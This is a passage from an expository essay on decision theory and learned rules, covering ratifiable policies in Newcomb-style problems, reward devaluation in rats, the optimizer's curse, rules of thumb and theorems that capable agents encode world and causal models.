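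Bell and colleagues describe the end points of such learning with a term from philosophy. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, provided that its estimates become accurate and it almost always takes the action that looks best in the end. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in the table. (A learner that stops exploring can stay with one-boxing, since it never finds out what two-boxing would pay.)

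A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between two cities, and Death goes to each with the same probability as the agent does. Surviving is worth 10. Tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy and also the best, with an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner always favours one of the cities, so it can't settle on the coin toss. As it explores less, Death meets it nearly every time and its average reward falls towards zero. In a variant of the problem, a learner that chose more randomly at first and slowly became decisive reliably found the best mixture. In other problems, even that kind of learner can't settle on any policy.

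When several policies are ratifiable, the learner may settle on a poor one. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of its own policy, and each receives 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because the agent would earn nothing if it switched to A while the copy still chose B.

These findings don't contradict Oesterheld's, because in his argument each choice is correlated with the contents of the box in the learner's experience. Here the predictor can't foresee the individual draw, so under any fixed policy the contents are independent of the choice, and the average for each action is a causal quantity.

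### Scoring whole policies

A designer can avoid the loss by scoring policies instead of actions. The average reward of a policy in the table is

$$V(p) = p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p$$

so trying out whole policies, each for long enough that the predictor adjusts, leads straight to one-boxing. The slope of $V$ shows what an action-by-action learner leaves out:

$$\frac{dV}{dp} = \underbrace{10p - (10p+5)}_{-5} + \underbrace{10p + 10(1-p)}_{+10} = 5$$

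The −5 is the loss from taking one box more often while the predictor's behaviour stays the same, and the +10 is the gain from the predictor filling the box more often. The usual policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it earned more than the alternatives, but they follow only the −5. The predictor's response to the policy is also why the earlier proof that the best rule picks the best action for each piece of evidence had to assume that the probabilities don't change with the rule.

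Bell and colleagues mention research on learning to predict reward from the entire policy. This would in principle avoid the problem, but they say it is not yet clear whether it is practical. There are usually far more policies than actions, and each trial needs time for others to react.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that scores whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't put a probability on every possibility, and it ranks policies by their worst-case expected value. The open box held 1 and the closed box 10 or nothing. With a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$, the average reward for one-boxing with probability $p$ is

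$$10\,\bigl[p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha\bigr] + (1-p)$$

which rises with $p$ when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, as it should. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 2. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the game of matching choices.

The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested how it chooses, not whether it could learn. Any agent with the same knowledge that maximised this formula over $p$ would have done the same. The experiment supports scoring whole policies, but the worst-case reasoning seems to add little in this test.

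### Two assessments

Causal theorists can accept all these results and still recommend two-boxing. Their standard reply to the point that one-boxers end up richer is that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. One-boxers chose between £1,000,000 and £1,001,000, while two-boxers chose between nothing and £1,000. On this view, Bell's learner correctly discovers that two-boxing pays 5 more, and its low income is due to the predictor rather than the choice. Wells also constructs a problem in which the complaint about riches counts against the evidential theory instead. The evidential theory can also recommend paying to avoid information. If the predictor threatened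 to reveal the contents of the closed box, an evidential agent would pay £100,000 to stop it, because the agent would take both boxes after seeing the contents, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the closed box empty.

Evidential theorists think it matters that the two-boxer's poor result is so easy to foresee. David Lewis accused them of "managing the news" like an ostrich, but Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, find the charge questionable. They say that to work out how much an act would yield, one should consider only the worlds in which the agent performs it, and $P(s \mid a)$ is just how likely $s$ is in those worlds. Oesterheld's learner does this with its own history and averages £950,000. Bell's learner gets 5, although a policy worth 10 was available. It is also awkward for the causal theory that, before the prediction,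 a causal agent would pay up to £899,000 to be protected from its own later reasoning. The money would buy a device that forced the agent to take one box, which would cause the predictor to fill that box.

The philosophical dispute is still open. Huttegger notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that several contemporary philosophers lean towards the evidential side, and that some evidentialists have tried to bring their theory closer to causal intuitions.

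A designer who releases a rule before anyone has predicted it doesn't have to choose between the causal and evidential formulas. The choice of rule then causes the prediction as well as indicating it, so both formulas favour a rule that one-boxes. They can disagree again if the predictions are based on an older version. Suppose other drivers have learned from last year's software that a car is assertive, and won't notice an update for months. The causal formula treats their expectations as fixed for those months, so it favours whatever driving style works best given those expectations. The evidential formula gives the same answer unless the designer's decision is evidence of what those drivers already expect.

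## What is lost when goals, beliefs or questions change

A rule can be Bayes-optimal when its designer releases it and a poor choice a year later, because the losses or the climate have changed or because people now want to know something else. An agent that stores its beliefs and values separately can replace the part that changed, but the two-entry umbrella rule has no separate beliefs or values to replace.

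### Changing one number at a time

So far, getting wet has cost 4 and it has rained on 30% of days. The table gives the average cost per morning when one or both of these numbers change. (The last column is explained further on.)

| Situation | Follow the forecast | Always carry | Never carry | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| Getting wet costs 12 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 3.60 | 0 |
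| Rain on 5% of days | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Both changes | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

An agent that calculates expected value needs only to update whatever has changed and recalculate. If the loss from getting wet rises to 12, the threshold for carrying the umbrella falls from 0.25 to 0.083, so even the 10% chance of rain after a dry forecast justifies carrying it. If instead rain becomes rare, the chance of rain after a rain forecast falls from 63% to 17%, and leaving the umbrella at home is better whatever the forecast. If both change, following the forecast is best again. An agent that has only the rule can't work any of this out, because the rule implies only that the chance of rain used to be above the threshold after a rain forecast and below it after a dry one.

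How much work retraining takes depends on what the designer kept. If the designer still has the old diary of forecasts and weather, a change in the losses requires no new data, because the four rules can be scored again with 12 in place of 4. A change in the climate is harder, because the diary describes the old climate. If nobody announces the new frequency of rain, the designer needs about 450 days of new records before "never carry" beats "follow the forecast" by two standard errors. An agent that already knows the forecast's accuracy only has to establish that it rains on fewer than one day in 13, which takes about 260 days by the same standard.

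### Goals as inputs

A designer who expects the losses to vary can make them an input to the rule, as Straub and colleagues did. The rule then needs no retraining when the losses change within the range that training covered.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MetaBFM, a system that can adapt to rewards it never encountered in training. After training to control a simulated walker in 10,000 environments, with walking as the only reward, it adapted to new rewards in new environments. In another test, it trained on 45 tasks from a robotics benchmark, then adapted to an unseen reward for reaching a target in all 50 of the benchmark's environments.

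So a new goal doesn't always mean new training, which is the best reply to the complaint about learned rules. But the targets in the robotics test came from states that agents had already visited while exploring, and the new goal called only for familiar kinds of behaviour. The results are less informative about goals that need new skills. (There are also proofs that a rule which can pursue enough different goals must encode a model of its environment, so such a system may have regained the separate parts in a hidden form.)

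### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists can directly test whether an animal acts on a stored rule or recalculates. They train the animal to work for a food, make the food unappealing, and see whether the animal keeps working for it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them another food that didn't depend on pressing. They then paired eating with an injection that causes illness, which gave the experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats were later allowed to press the lever again, no food came, so they couldn't learn anything new about the results of pressing.

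The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the other group. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Neither group had ever received a food it disliked for pressing, so a stored tendency to press would have been the same in both. The rats seem to have combined the knowledge that pressing brings this food with the separate knowledge that the food is now unpleasant.

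But after much longer training, rats in later experiments often kept pressing for the spoiled food. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains both results with two systems in the brain. A caching system stores the expected long-run reward of each action in each situation as a single number. A planning system stores what each action leads to, and works through the chain from pressing the lever to going to the food tray and eating. When the food loses its value, the planned value of pressing falls at once, but the cached value doesn't change until the rat presses the lever and gets the bad food.

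Planning makes better use of scarce experience, because observing one outcome immediately changes the values of all the actions that lead to it. But every step of the search can add errors. Cached values need no search, but they take longer to become accurate. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain relies on whichever system's value estimates are less uncertain.

In simulations by Daw and colleagues, planning controlled lever pressing early in training and caching took over later. Planning kept control of visits to the food tray, which are only one step from the reward. It also kept control when there were two actions for two different foods, because the same amount of experience then had to cover more possibilities. Experiments with rats had found the same pattern. Daw and colleagues aimed to explain this pattern and did not try to fit the exact response rates. Brain lesions provide further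 evidence for two systems. Some keep rats sensitive to the food's value despite long training, and others make them insensitive even after moderate training.

Animals don't update as cleanly as an agent that replaces one stored value with another. In Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson's *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After one session with the sugar water, an injection made them ill. The next day they performed the action closest to the reward less often, but the earlier one just as often. In a second experiment, only rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness performed the earlier action less often.

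It is doubtful that long training makes people insensitive to changes in a reward's value. A 2009 study found that it did, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to show the effect, two of them with the original task. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026), 107 students trained for one or three days to press keys for money, and then one of the rewards began to count as a loss. The amount of training made no difference. Apparent habits were more common among students who had misunderstood the change, and data from two earlier studies similarly linked apparent habits to ineffective devaluation. These people may have kept pressing because they still wanted the reward. Long training doesn't always produce habits in rats either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol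 addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive to its value after at least 100 sessions.

But passing the test doesn't prove recalculation, because a stored rule would also pass if it took the food's current appeal as an input and had been trained on foods of varying appeal.

### Pricing information before buying it

If the forecast is no longer free, the most worth paying for it is the lowest average cost without it minus the lowest with it. In the original case, that is 1.00 − 0.62 = 0.38 per morning. The last column of the table gives this figure for each situation. The forecast is worthless if only one of the numbers changes, because the best rule then ignores it, but it is worth 0.25 if both do.

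A second forecaster might offer a forecast that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the first's. If the first forecast is rain, there is no point in buying the second, because even a dry forecast would leave the chance of rain at 30%, and carrying the umbrella would still be better. If the first forecast is dry, a second forecast of rain would raise the chance from 10% to 30% and change the decision. In that case the second forecast is worth about 0.05, averaged over its possible results. The two-entry rule does not contain the information needed to calculate these figures.

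A learned rule can still buy information sensibly if the designer includes buying among its actions and the price among its inputs. The network would learn to pay up to 0.05 after a dry forecast and nothing after a rain forecast, just as the networks trained on slot machines learned when to explore. The rule loses this ability only for sources of information that training didn't include. A calculating agent can work out what a new source is worth once it knows how accurate the source is and whether its errors are independent, but somebody has to find out both of those things first.

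### Combining and reusing an estimate

Suppose it rains on 10% of days. One person watches the clouds and another reads a barometer, and today each sign alone raises the chance of rain to 20%. Each person follows a good rule for their own sign and recommends leaving the umbrella at home, because 20% is below the 25% threshold for carrying it. But if the two signs are independent given the weather, each multiplies the odds of rain by 2.25. Together they raise the odds from 1/9 to 9/16, a probability of 36%, so carrying the umbrella is right. The two people can work this out only if they share their probabilities, not just their recommendations.

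A rule trained on both instruments would make the right choice, so this loss arises only when the evidence is first combined after training. This happens fairly often, for instance when a doctor has to combine a computer's recommendation with a symptom that the computer has no data on.

Estimates can also be used for decisions that nobody had in mind when making them. A firm may run a randomised experiment on two versions of a product to decide whether to launch the new one, then use the result to decide how many engineers should work on it. A researcher may later pool the result with other experiments. An exaggerated estimate does no harm to the launch decision if it falls on the right side of the threshold, but the staffing decision depends on the size of the effect. The case for training directly on a decision therefore weakens with each further use of the estimate.

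### Disputed decisions

Someone who carries an umbrella every day may expect a lot of rain or may hate getting wet. Weather records can show whether the expectation is right, but not how bad it is to get wet. A critic who sees only the rule doesn't know whether to dispute the expectation or the dislike of getting wet.

Keeping the belief separate isn't enough if nobody can examine it. In *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, Katsikopoulos and Canellas discuss Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison after considering a score from a program called COMPAS, which rated his risk of reoffending as high. The score only estimated risk, and the court chose the sentence. But the company that sold COMPAS kept its method secret, so Loomis couldn't challenge the reasoning, and the state's Supreme Court rejected his appeal. Outsiders could still check the program's predictions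 because it made them explicitly, which a program that output only sentencing decisions would not have done. The news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend, which the company disputed.

One reply is that people can criticise a rule that contains no probabilities, as long as it is short. Katsikopoulos and Canellas describe a study of several hundred London bail hearings. Simple rules using three facts predicted 89% of the magistrates' decisions in cases held back for testing, while methods that weighted 25 facts predicted 79%. One of these rules was to oppose bail unless the prosecution accepted it and neither the police nor an earlier court had imposed conditions. Because the rule is so short, anyone reading it can see that it isn't the thorough review the law expects.

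The rule doesn't reveal the magistrates' reasons, though. Katsikopoulos and Canellas favour the explanation that magistrates protect themselves from blame, which is a matter of values. But magistrates who trusted the police and prosecution to judge the risk would follow the same rule.

### Unfamiliar cases

A model of the evidence also predicts how often each piece of evidence should appear. In the original umbrella case, rain should be forecast on 38% of days. If only 23 of the next 100 forecasts are for rain, that is about three standard deviations too few, so the commuter can tell that something has changed without recording the weather. If the forecaster is as accurate as before, the new figure implies that it now rains on about 5% of days.

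But the posterior alone doesn't provide this warning, because Bayes' theorem divides by the probability of the evidence. The agent has to check that probability separately. When the evidence is this simple, the designer of a learned rule could easily repair the loss by counting forecasts to make the same check.

Without such a check, the rule's behaviour may give no sign that a case is unfamiliar. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that trained agents sometimes still act coherently in new environments while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. It studies agents trained to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. If every target in training is a red ball, success in training can't show whether an agent is looking for red things or for balls.

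*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes part of the problem to training for a high average reward. If a wrong goal fails only in rare layouts, those layouts hardly affect the average, just as the rare hail warnings hardly affected it in the umbrella network's training. The paper proves that an idealised method that minimises the largest regret would prevent this. Existing methods of that kind were more robust than standard training but still sometimes failed.

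Dominitz and Manski recall a 2001 exchange in which the statistician David Cox accepted that a black-box approach, which fits a rule directly to data, might be preferable when new cases closely resemble the training data. Under quite different conditions, he wrote, prediction without some understanding of the underlying process becomes "more and more tentative". Leo Breiman, a statistician who championed judging models by their accuracy on test data, agreed.

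### What calculation costs

Calculating also has disadvantages that a stored rule avoids, including the time it takes. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had to respond very quickly fell back on a trained response, but the same people pursued their current goal when they had longer to prepare. Calculating also depends on a model, which made the baker's plug-in method perform much worse when the model was badly wrong.

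A less obvious problem is that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated. Suppose two projects are both worth exactly 10, and an analyst's estimate of each is equally likely to be 8 or 12, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. The higher estimate is 12 in three cases out of four and 8 in the fourth, so it averages 11, although the project is worth only 10. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it comes from the selection, not from bias in the estimates.

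The proof is short. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ for its estimate, and let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

because $b$ has the highest true value and $c$ has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment on the left must average zero or more.

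The size of the effect depends on the number of options and how much they differ. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options with equal true values and independent, normally distributed errors. The expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. The effect shrinks when one option is clearly best, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction gives 0.54 instead of 0.22 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 for values three standard deviations apart.

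An inflated estimate needn't mean a bad choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), that the curse lies in the over-optimistic estimate of value. In the example with two equal projects, either choice is fine. The choice itself can go wrong when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose the true values of projects vary around 0 with a variance of 1, and the errors are also normally distributed. If an estimate's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected true value is

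$$E[v \mid \hat v] = \frac{\hat v}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

A rough estimate of 2 with an error variance of 3 then implies an expected value of 0.5, while a careful estimate of 1 with an error variance of 0.25 implies 0.8. Someone who takes the estimates at face value therefore picks the worse project.

Smith and Winkler recommend the same formula as the remedy. An agent that combines its estimates with a correct prior in this way should not expect to be disappointed on average, so the curse is not a fault of expected-value maximisation carried out in full. In practice people often leave the prior out, and Ben-Haim asks where they are supposed to get it. Firms that run many experiments can draw on past results. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) propose a Bayesian correction for product changes that firms launch because their test results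 looked good.

A designer who scores many learned rules on the same records and keeps the best one will also find that its score was too high, and needs fresh records for a fair test. But a rule trained on what past projects actually delivered can learn to discount rough estimates without anyone writing down a prior.

### The case for rules of thumb

Some researchers argue for rules much simpler than anything a neural network learns. Katsikopoulos and Canellas report a comparison on 64 classification tasks between CART, a standard method for growing decision trees, and two kinds of simple rule. One goes through a few questions in order and can stop after any of them. The other, called tallying, counts the signs for and against and weights them equally. On average, CART was wrong in 20.4% of cases and each kind of simple rule in 20.9%. CART did better on easy tasks, and the simple rules on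 hard ones.

A simple rule requires few estimates, so there is less to get wrong when data are scarce or the world is changing. For example, predicting doctor visits for flu from the latest official figure alone was more accurate than using Google Flu Trends, a complex system built on large amounts of data. Katsikopoulos and Canellas suggest that complex methods are clearly more accurate only in stable conditions.

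This is good evidence against needless complexity, but weaker evidence against calculating expected value. CART is also a learned rule, so the comparison was between simple and complex rules. All mistakes also counted equally, although missing a cancer and raising a false alarm have very different consequences.

A simple rule can cope with a change of goals if the evidence is strong enough. One tallying rule is to carry the umbrella if at least five of the ten forecasters predict rain. With rain on 30% of days, this rule is best when the loss from getting wet is between 3.3 and 38, whereas following a single forecast is best only between 1.6 and 10.3. The tallying rule therefore remains best when the loss rises from 4 to 12, but the two-entry rule does not. If rain becomes rare instead, the best threshold rises to six forecasters, but a commuter who keeps to five loses only about 0.02 per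 morning.

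## Whether broad competence requires a world model

The two-entry umbrella rule contains no probabilities, but an observer can work out the chance of rain from the best rule that also takes the loss from getting wet as an input. Carrying the umbrella is a loss of 1, so this rule switches to carrying it when the loss from getting wet reaches 1 divided by the chance of rain. As that loss rises, the rule switches at 1.58 after a rain forecast and at 10.3 after a dry one. Dividing 1 by these numbers gives the posterior probabilities of rain, 63% and 10%.

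Several recent theorems generalise this. They show that if a rule does well enough on a wide enough range of tasks, its choices determine an accurate model of its environment, even if its designer never built one in.

### Goals as inputs, and how often the agent may fail

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state $s$. When it takes action $a$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and these probabilities never change. The agent can reach any state from any other by some sequence of actions.

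The agent is a rule whose inputs are a goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and a goal can also offer a choice of sequences. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault.

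The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent with *failure rate* $\delta$ must achieve every goal up to depth $n$ at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. For example, if the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Here, a world model means a set of estimates of the probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$ with a known limit on their error. This is narrower than common usage. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model of the world.

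### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that pushing a sticky door opens it 70% of the time. A tester asks an agent to raise one arm and then push the door ten times, taking as long as it likes to get back to the door between pushes. To achieve the goal, the door must open at most $k$ times if the agent raised its left arm, or more than $k$ times if it raised its right. Nothing the agent does later changes how likely each push is to work, so it should raise the arm whose condition is more likely to be met.

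| $k$ | Door opens at most $k$ times | Door opens more than $k$ times | Choice of an optimal agent | Choice with a failure rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than 6 | either |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most 7 | either |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most 8 | at most 8 |

As the tester raises $k$, an optimal agent switches at 7, so the estimate for the door is 7/10. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can pick the less likely result if it is at least half as likely as the other. It may therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

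An optimal agent always switches at the median number of successes. For other agents, Richens and colleagues prove that the switch comes within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average number. A goal with $N$ attempts has depth $2N+1$, because it consists of the first action and two steps for each attempt. This gives the bound in their theorem:

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

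For a probability of 0.5 and a depth of 51, which allows 25 attempts, the error is at most 0.10 if the agent is optimal and 0.14 if its failure rate is 0.5. The first figure is also the standard error that someone would have after watching 25 real attempts. (For nearly optimal agents the true error is usually smaller, and shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$.)

Even an agent that performs much worse than the best one reveals the probabilities if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 0.99, the error bound is a useless 1 at a goal depth of 51, but it falls to 0.10 at a depth of about 5,000.

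The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a probability of 0.01 and a depth of 51, an optimal agent's error can be as large as 0.02, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need to learn only the more common transitions.

### Goals that end after one step

The formula gives no useful bound for goals of depth 1, and a second theorem shows that no other method could do better when every goal is to be in one of certain states right after the next action. An optimal agent for such goals only has to know which action is most likely to succeed. If it prefers pushing a door to pulling it, pushing must be at least as likely to open the door, but we can't tell how likely either is, since both could work 1% of the time or 99%.

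The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, whatever the transition probabilities are, so no procedure can narrow down any of those probabilities from the agent's choices.

The umbrella rule did reveal probabilities after a single step, because the risk could be compared with the known loss of 1 from carrying the umbrella. A one-step goal that either succeeds or fails offers no known quantity for comparison. Repeated attempts provide one, because the tester can calculate how the result of ten pushes depends on the chance that one push works.

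### Extracting a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and estimated the probabilities of these results from the agents' choices alone. The table gives the average error.

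| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any useful value of $\delta$. The method still worked, and the error fell roughly with the square root of the depth an agent could handle at an average failure rate of 4%. A low average failure rate may therefore be enough in practice.

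But these agents already had a world model, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The extraction method had no access to them. The remaining error of 0.031 is about the error expected in the agents' own estimates, since 10,000 steps provide roughly 100 observations of each action in each state. The experiment is good evidence that the extraction works, but it doesn't show that an agent trained without a model would become competent enough for the method to extract one.

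### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise will succeed half of the time, whatever the door is like. Its failure rate is therefore never above 0.5, and its choices reveal nothing. For this reason the extended theorem requires a failure rate below 0.5. With $N$ attempts, the bound is

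$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For a probability of 0.5 and 25 attempts, this gives 0.18 for an optimal agent and 0.28 for one with a failure rate of 0.4. If the agent never randomises, the values are 0.10 and 0.13.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The tester can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a door opens 70% of the time, the probability of ten openings in a row is 2.8%, of three failures 2.7%, and of two failures 9%. An optimal agent therefore prefers ten openings to three failures, but two failures to ten openings. Both preferences are optimal only if the door opens roughly 70% to 75% of the time.

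The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals have no time limit. An agent that acts at random will eventually have pushed the door ten times, perhaps without noticing, so only its first action requires any knowledge. The result also depends on the goals referring to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if they referred only to what the agent can observe, an agent that always sees the same thing could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

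Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies tests that refer to observations. In that setting, the true transitions may be impossible to recover, since different hidden processes can produce the same observations. Nayebi instead proves that an agent with low regret needs a memory that distinguishes between histories after which it should expect different things.

Nayebi's proofs limit only the average regret over a set of tests, so the agent may fail some of them badly. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. Choosing the wrong side with probability $w$ lowers the success rate by $0.6w$, which is $0.75w$ as a share of the best possible 80%. If the average shortfall on such bets is 3%, the agent chooses the wrong side only 4% of the time. When a bet is close to even, a small shortfall is much weaker evidence that the agent chooses the right side, because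 a wrong choice barely lowers the success rate.

Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the similar observation that general agents don't perform equally well on all tasks, and gives its guarantees for one transition at a time. For example, a robot's choices might encode an accurate model of a building's doors but nothing about its lifts.

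### Why coping with change requires causal knowledge

So far the goals have varied while the environment stayed the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a thermostat whose output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat raises its output, which makes the room colder still. It keeps the temperature right only as long as its environment works as before.

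Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what an agent must know if its regret stays low after many changes to its situation. The changes include fixing a variable at a certain value, shifting it, flipping it from yes to no, hiding one of the agent's inputs, and random mixtures of them.

Knowing which things usually occur together isn't enough to always act well after a change. The two hospitals described earlier had identical records, but treatment helped patients in one and harmed them in the other. An agent that always acts well after a change must act differently in two such worlds, so an observer could tell from its actions which world it is in.

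Levine explains the proof with a choice between two treatments. Adding an earlier drug to the example shows how the method uncovers a cause. Suppose an infection has two forms. Treatment A cures only form 1, and treatment B cures only form 2. The earlier drug may affect which form a patient has, and the tester wants to know $r$, the probability that a patient has form 1 when everyone gets that drug.

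The tester announces a mixture of two changes. With probability $q$, every patient gets the earlier drug. Otherwise, every infection becomes form 2. Treatment A then works with probability $qr$ and treatment B with probability $1-qr$. An optimal agent therefore chooses B when $q$ is small and switches to A when $qr$ reaches one half, so

$$r = P(\text{form 1} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \frac{1}{2\,q_{\text{switch}}}$$

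If the agent switches at $q = 0.625$, $r$ is 0.8. The tester then repeats the procedure, withholding the earlier drug from everyone instead of giving it. If the agent now switches at $q = 0.833$, the probability of form 1 without the drug is 0.6. The drug therefore raises the probability of form 1 from 0.6 to 0.8, and the agent never has to observe the form of the infection. If $r$ is below one half, the agent never switches, and the tester has to mix in form 1 instead of form 2.

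Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent is optimal after every change of this type, its policy determines the causal diagram and the probabilities for all variables that influence the utility. If the agent has some regret, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the regret when it is small, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that someone with the causal model can work out a good policy after any of these changes.

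### What the causal theorem assumes

The theorem requires the tester to know the utility function and which variables exist, and the best action to depend on how the environment behaves. It also holds only for "almost all" environments, which excludes exact coincidences. For example, one variable might change the spread of another but never its average, and so never affect an expected utility or a decision.

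The agent is told which change has occurred. This is unrealistic but makes the theorem stronger, because an agent that had to detect the change itself would need at least as much knowledge. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to learn its effects.

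A more restrictive assumption is that the agent's action doesn't alter the variables its utility depends on. This holds in diagnosis and prediction, but not for a robot that moves objects. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of the result without it.

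The hardest condition to meet is that the agent must do well after changes to every variable that influences the utility, including variables it never observes. No actual doctor is that adaptable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that can cope with only some of these changes would have learned part of the causal model. That seems reasonable, but the theorem doesn't establish how much of the model the agent would have learned.

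Coping with new environments also requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues give the example of a state with two variables, one of which influences the other. The transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but they usually don't determine which variable is the cause. An agent needs to know which one is the cause only if someone might interfere with one of them.

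### Information that a rule contains but may not use

These theorems come closer to showing that a learned rule has beliefs than the older representation theorems do. The older theorems can assign probabilities and utilities even to an agent that acts entirely at random, and those probabilities need have nothing to do with the world, whereas the new theorems recover the true ones. The new theorems are also more informative than the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, which people often cite as showing that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. As Richens and colleagues point out, a controller that always does the same thing can satisfy that theorem.

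But a rule need not use the information that someone else can recover from it. An umbrella rule could store only the two switching points, 1.58 and 10.3, and compare the current loss with one of them. It would never calculate a chance of rain, although an observer could calculate one from its choices. In principle, a giant table could list the right action for every goal and history. The theorem would apply to the table, even though looking up an entry involves no planning.

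Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain", the verb in the other version's title, is better because "need" suggests that the agent relies on the model.

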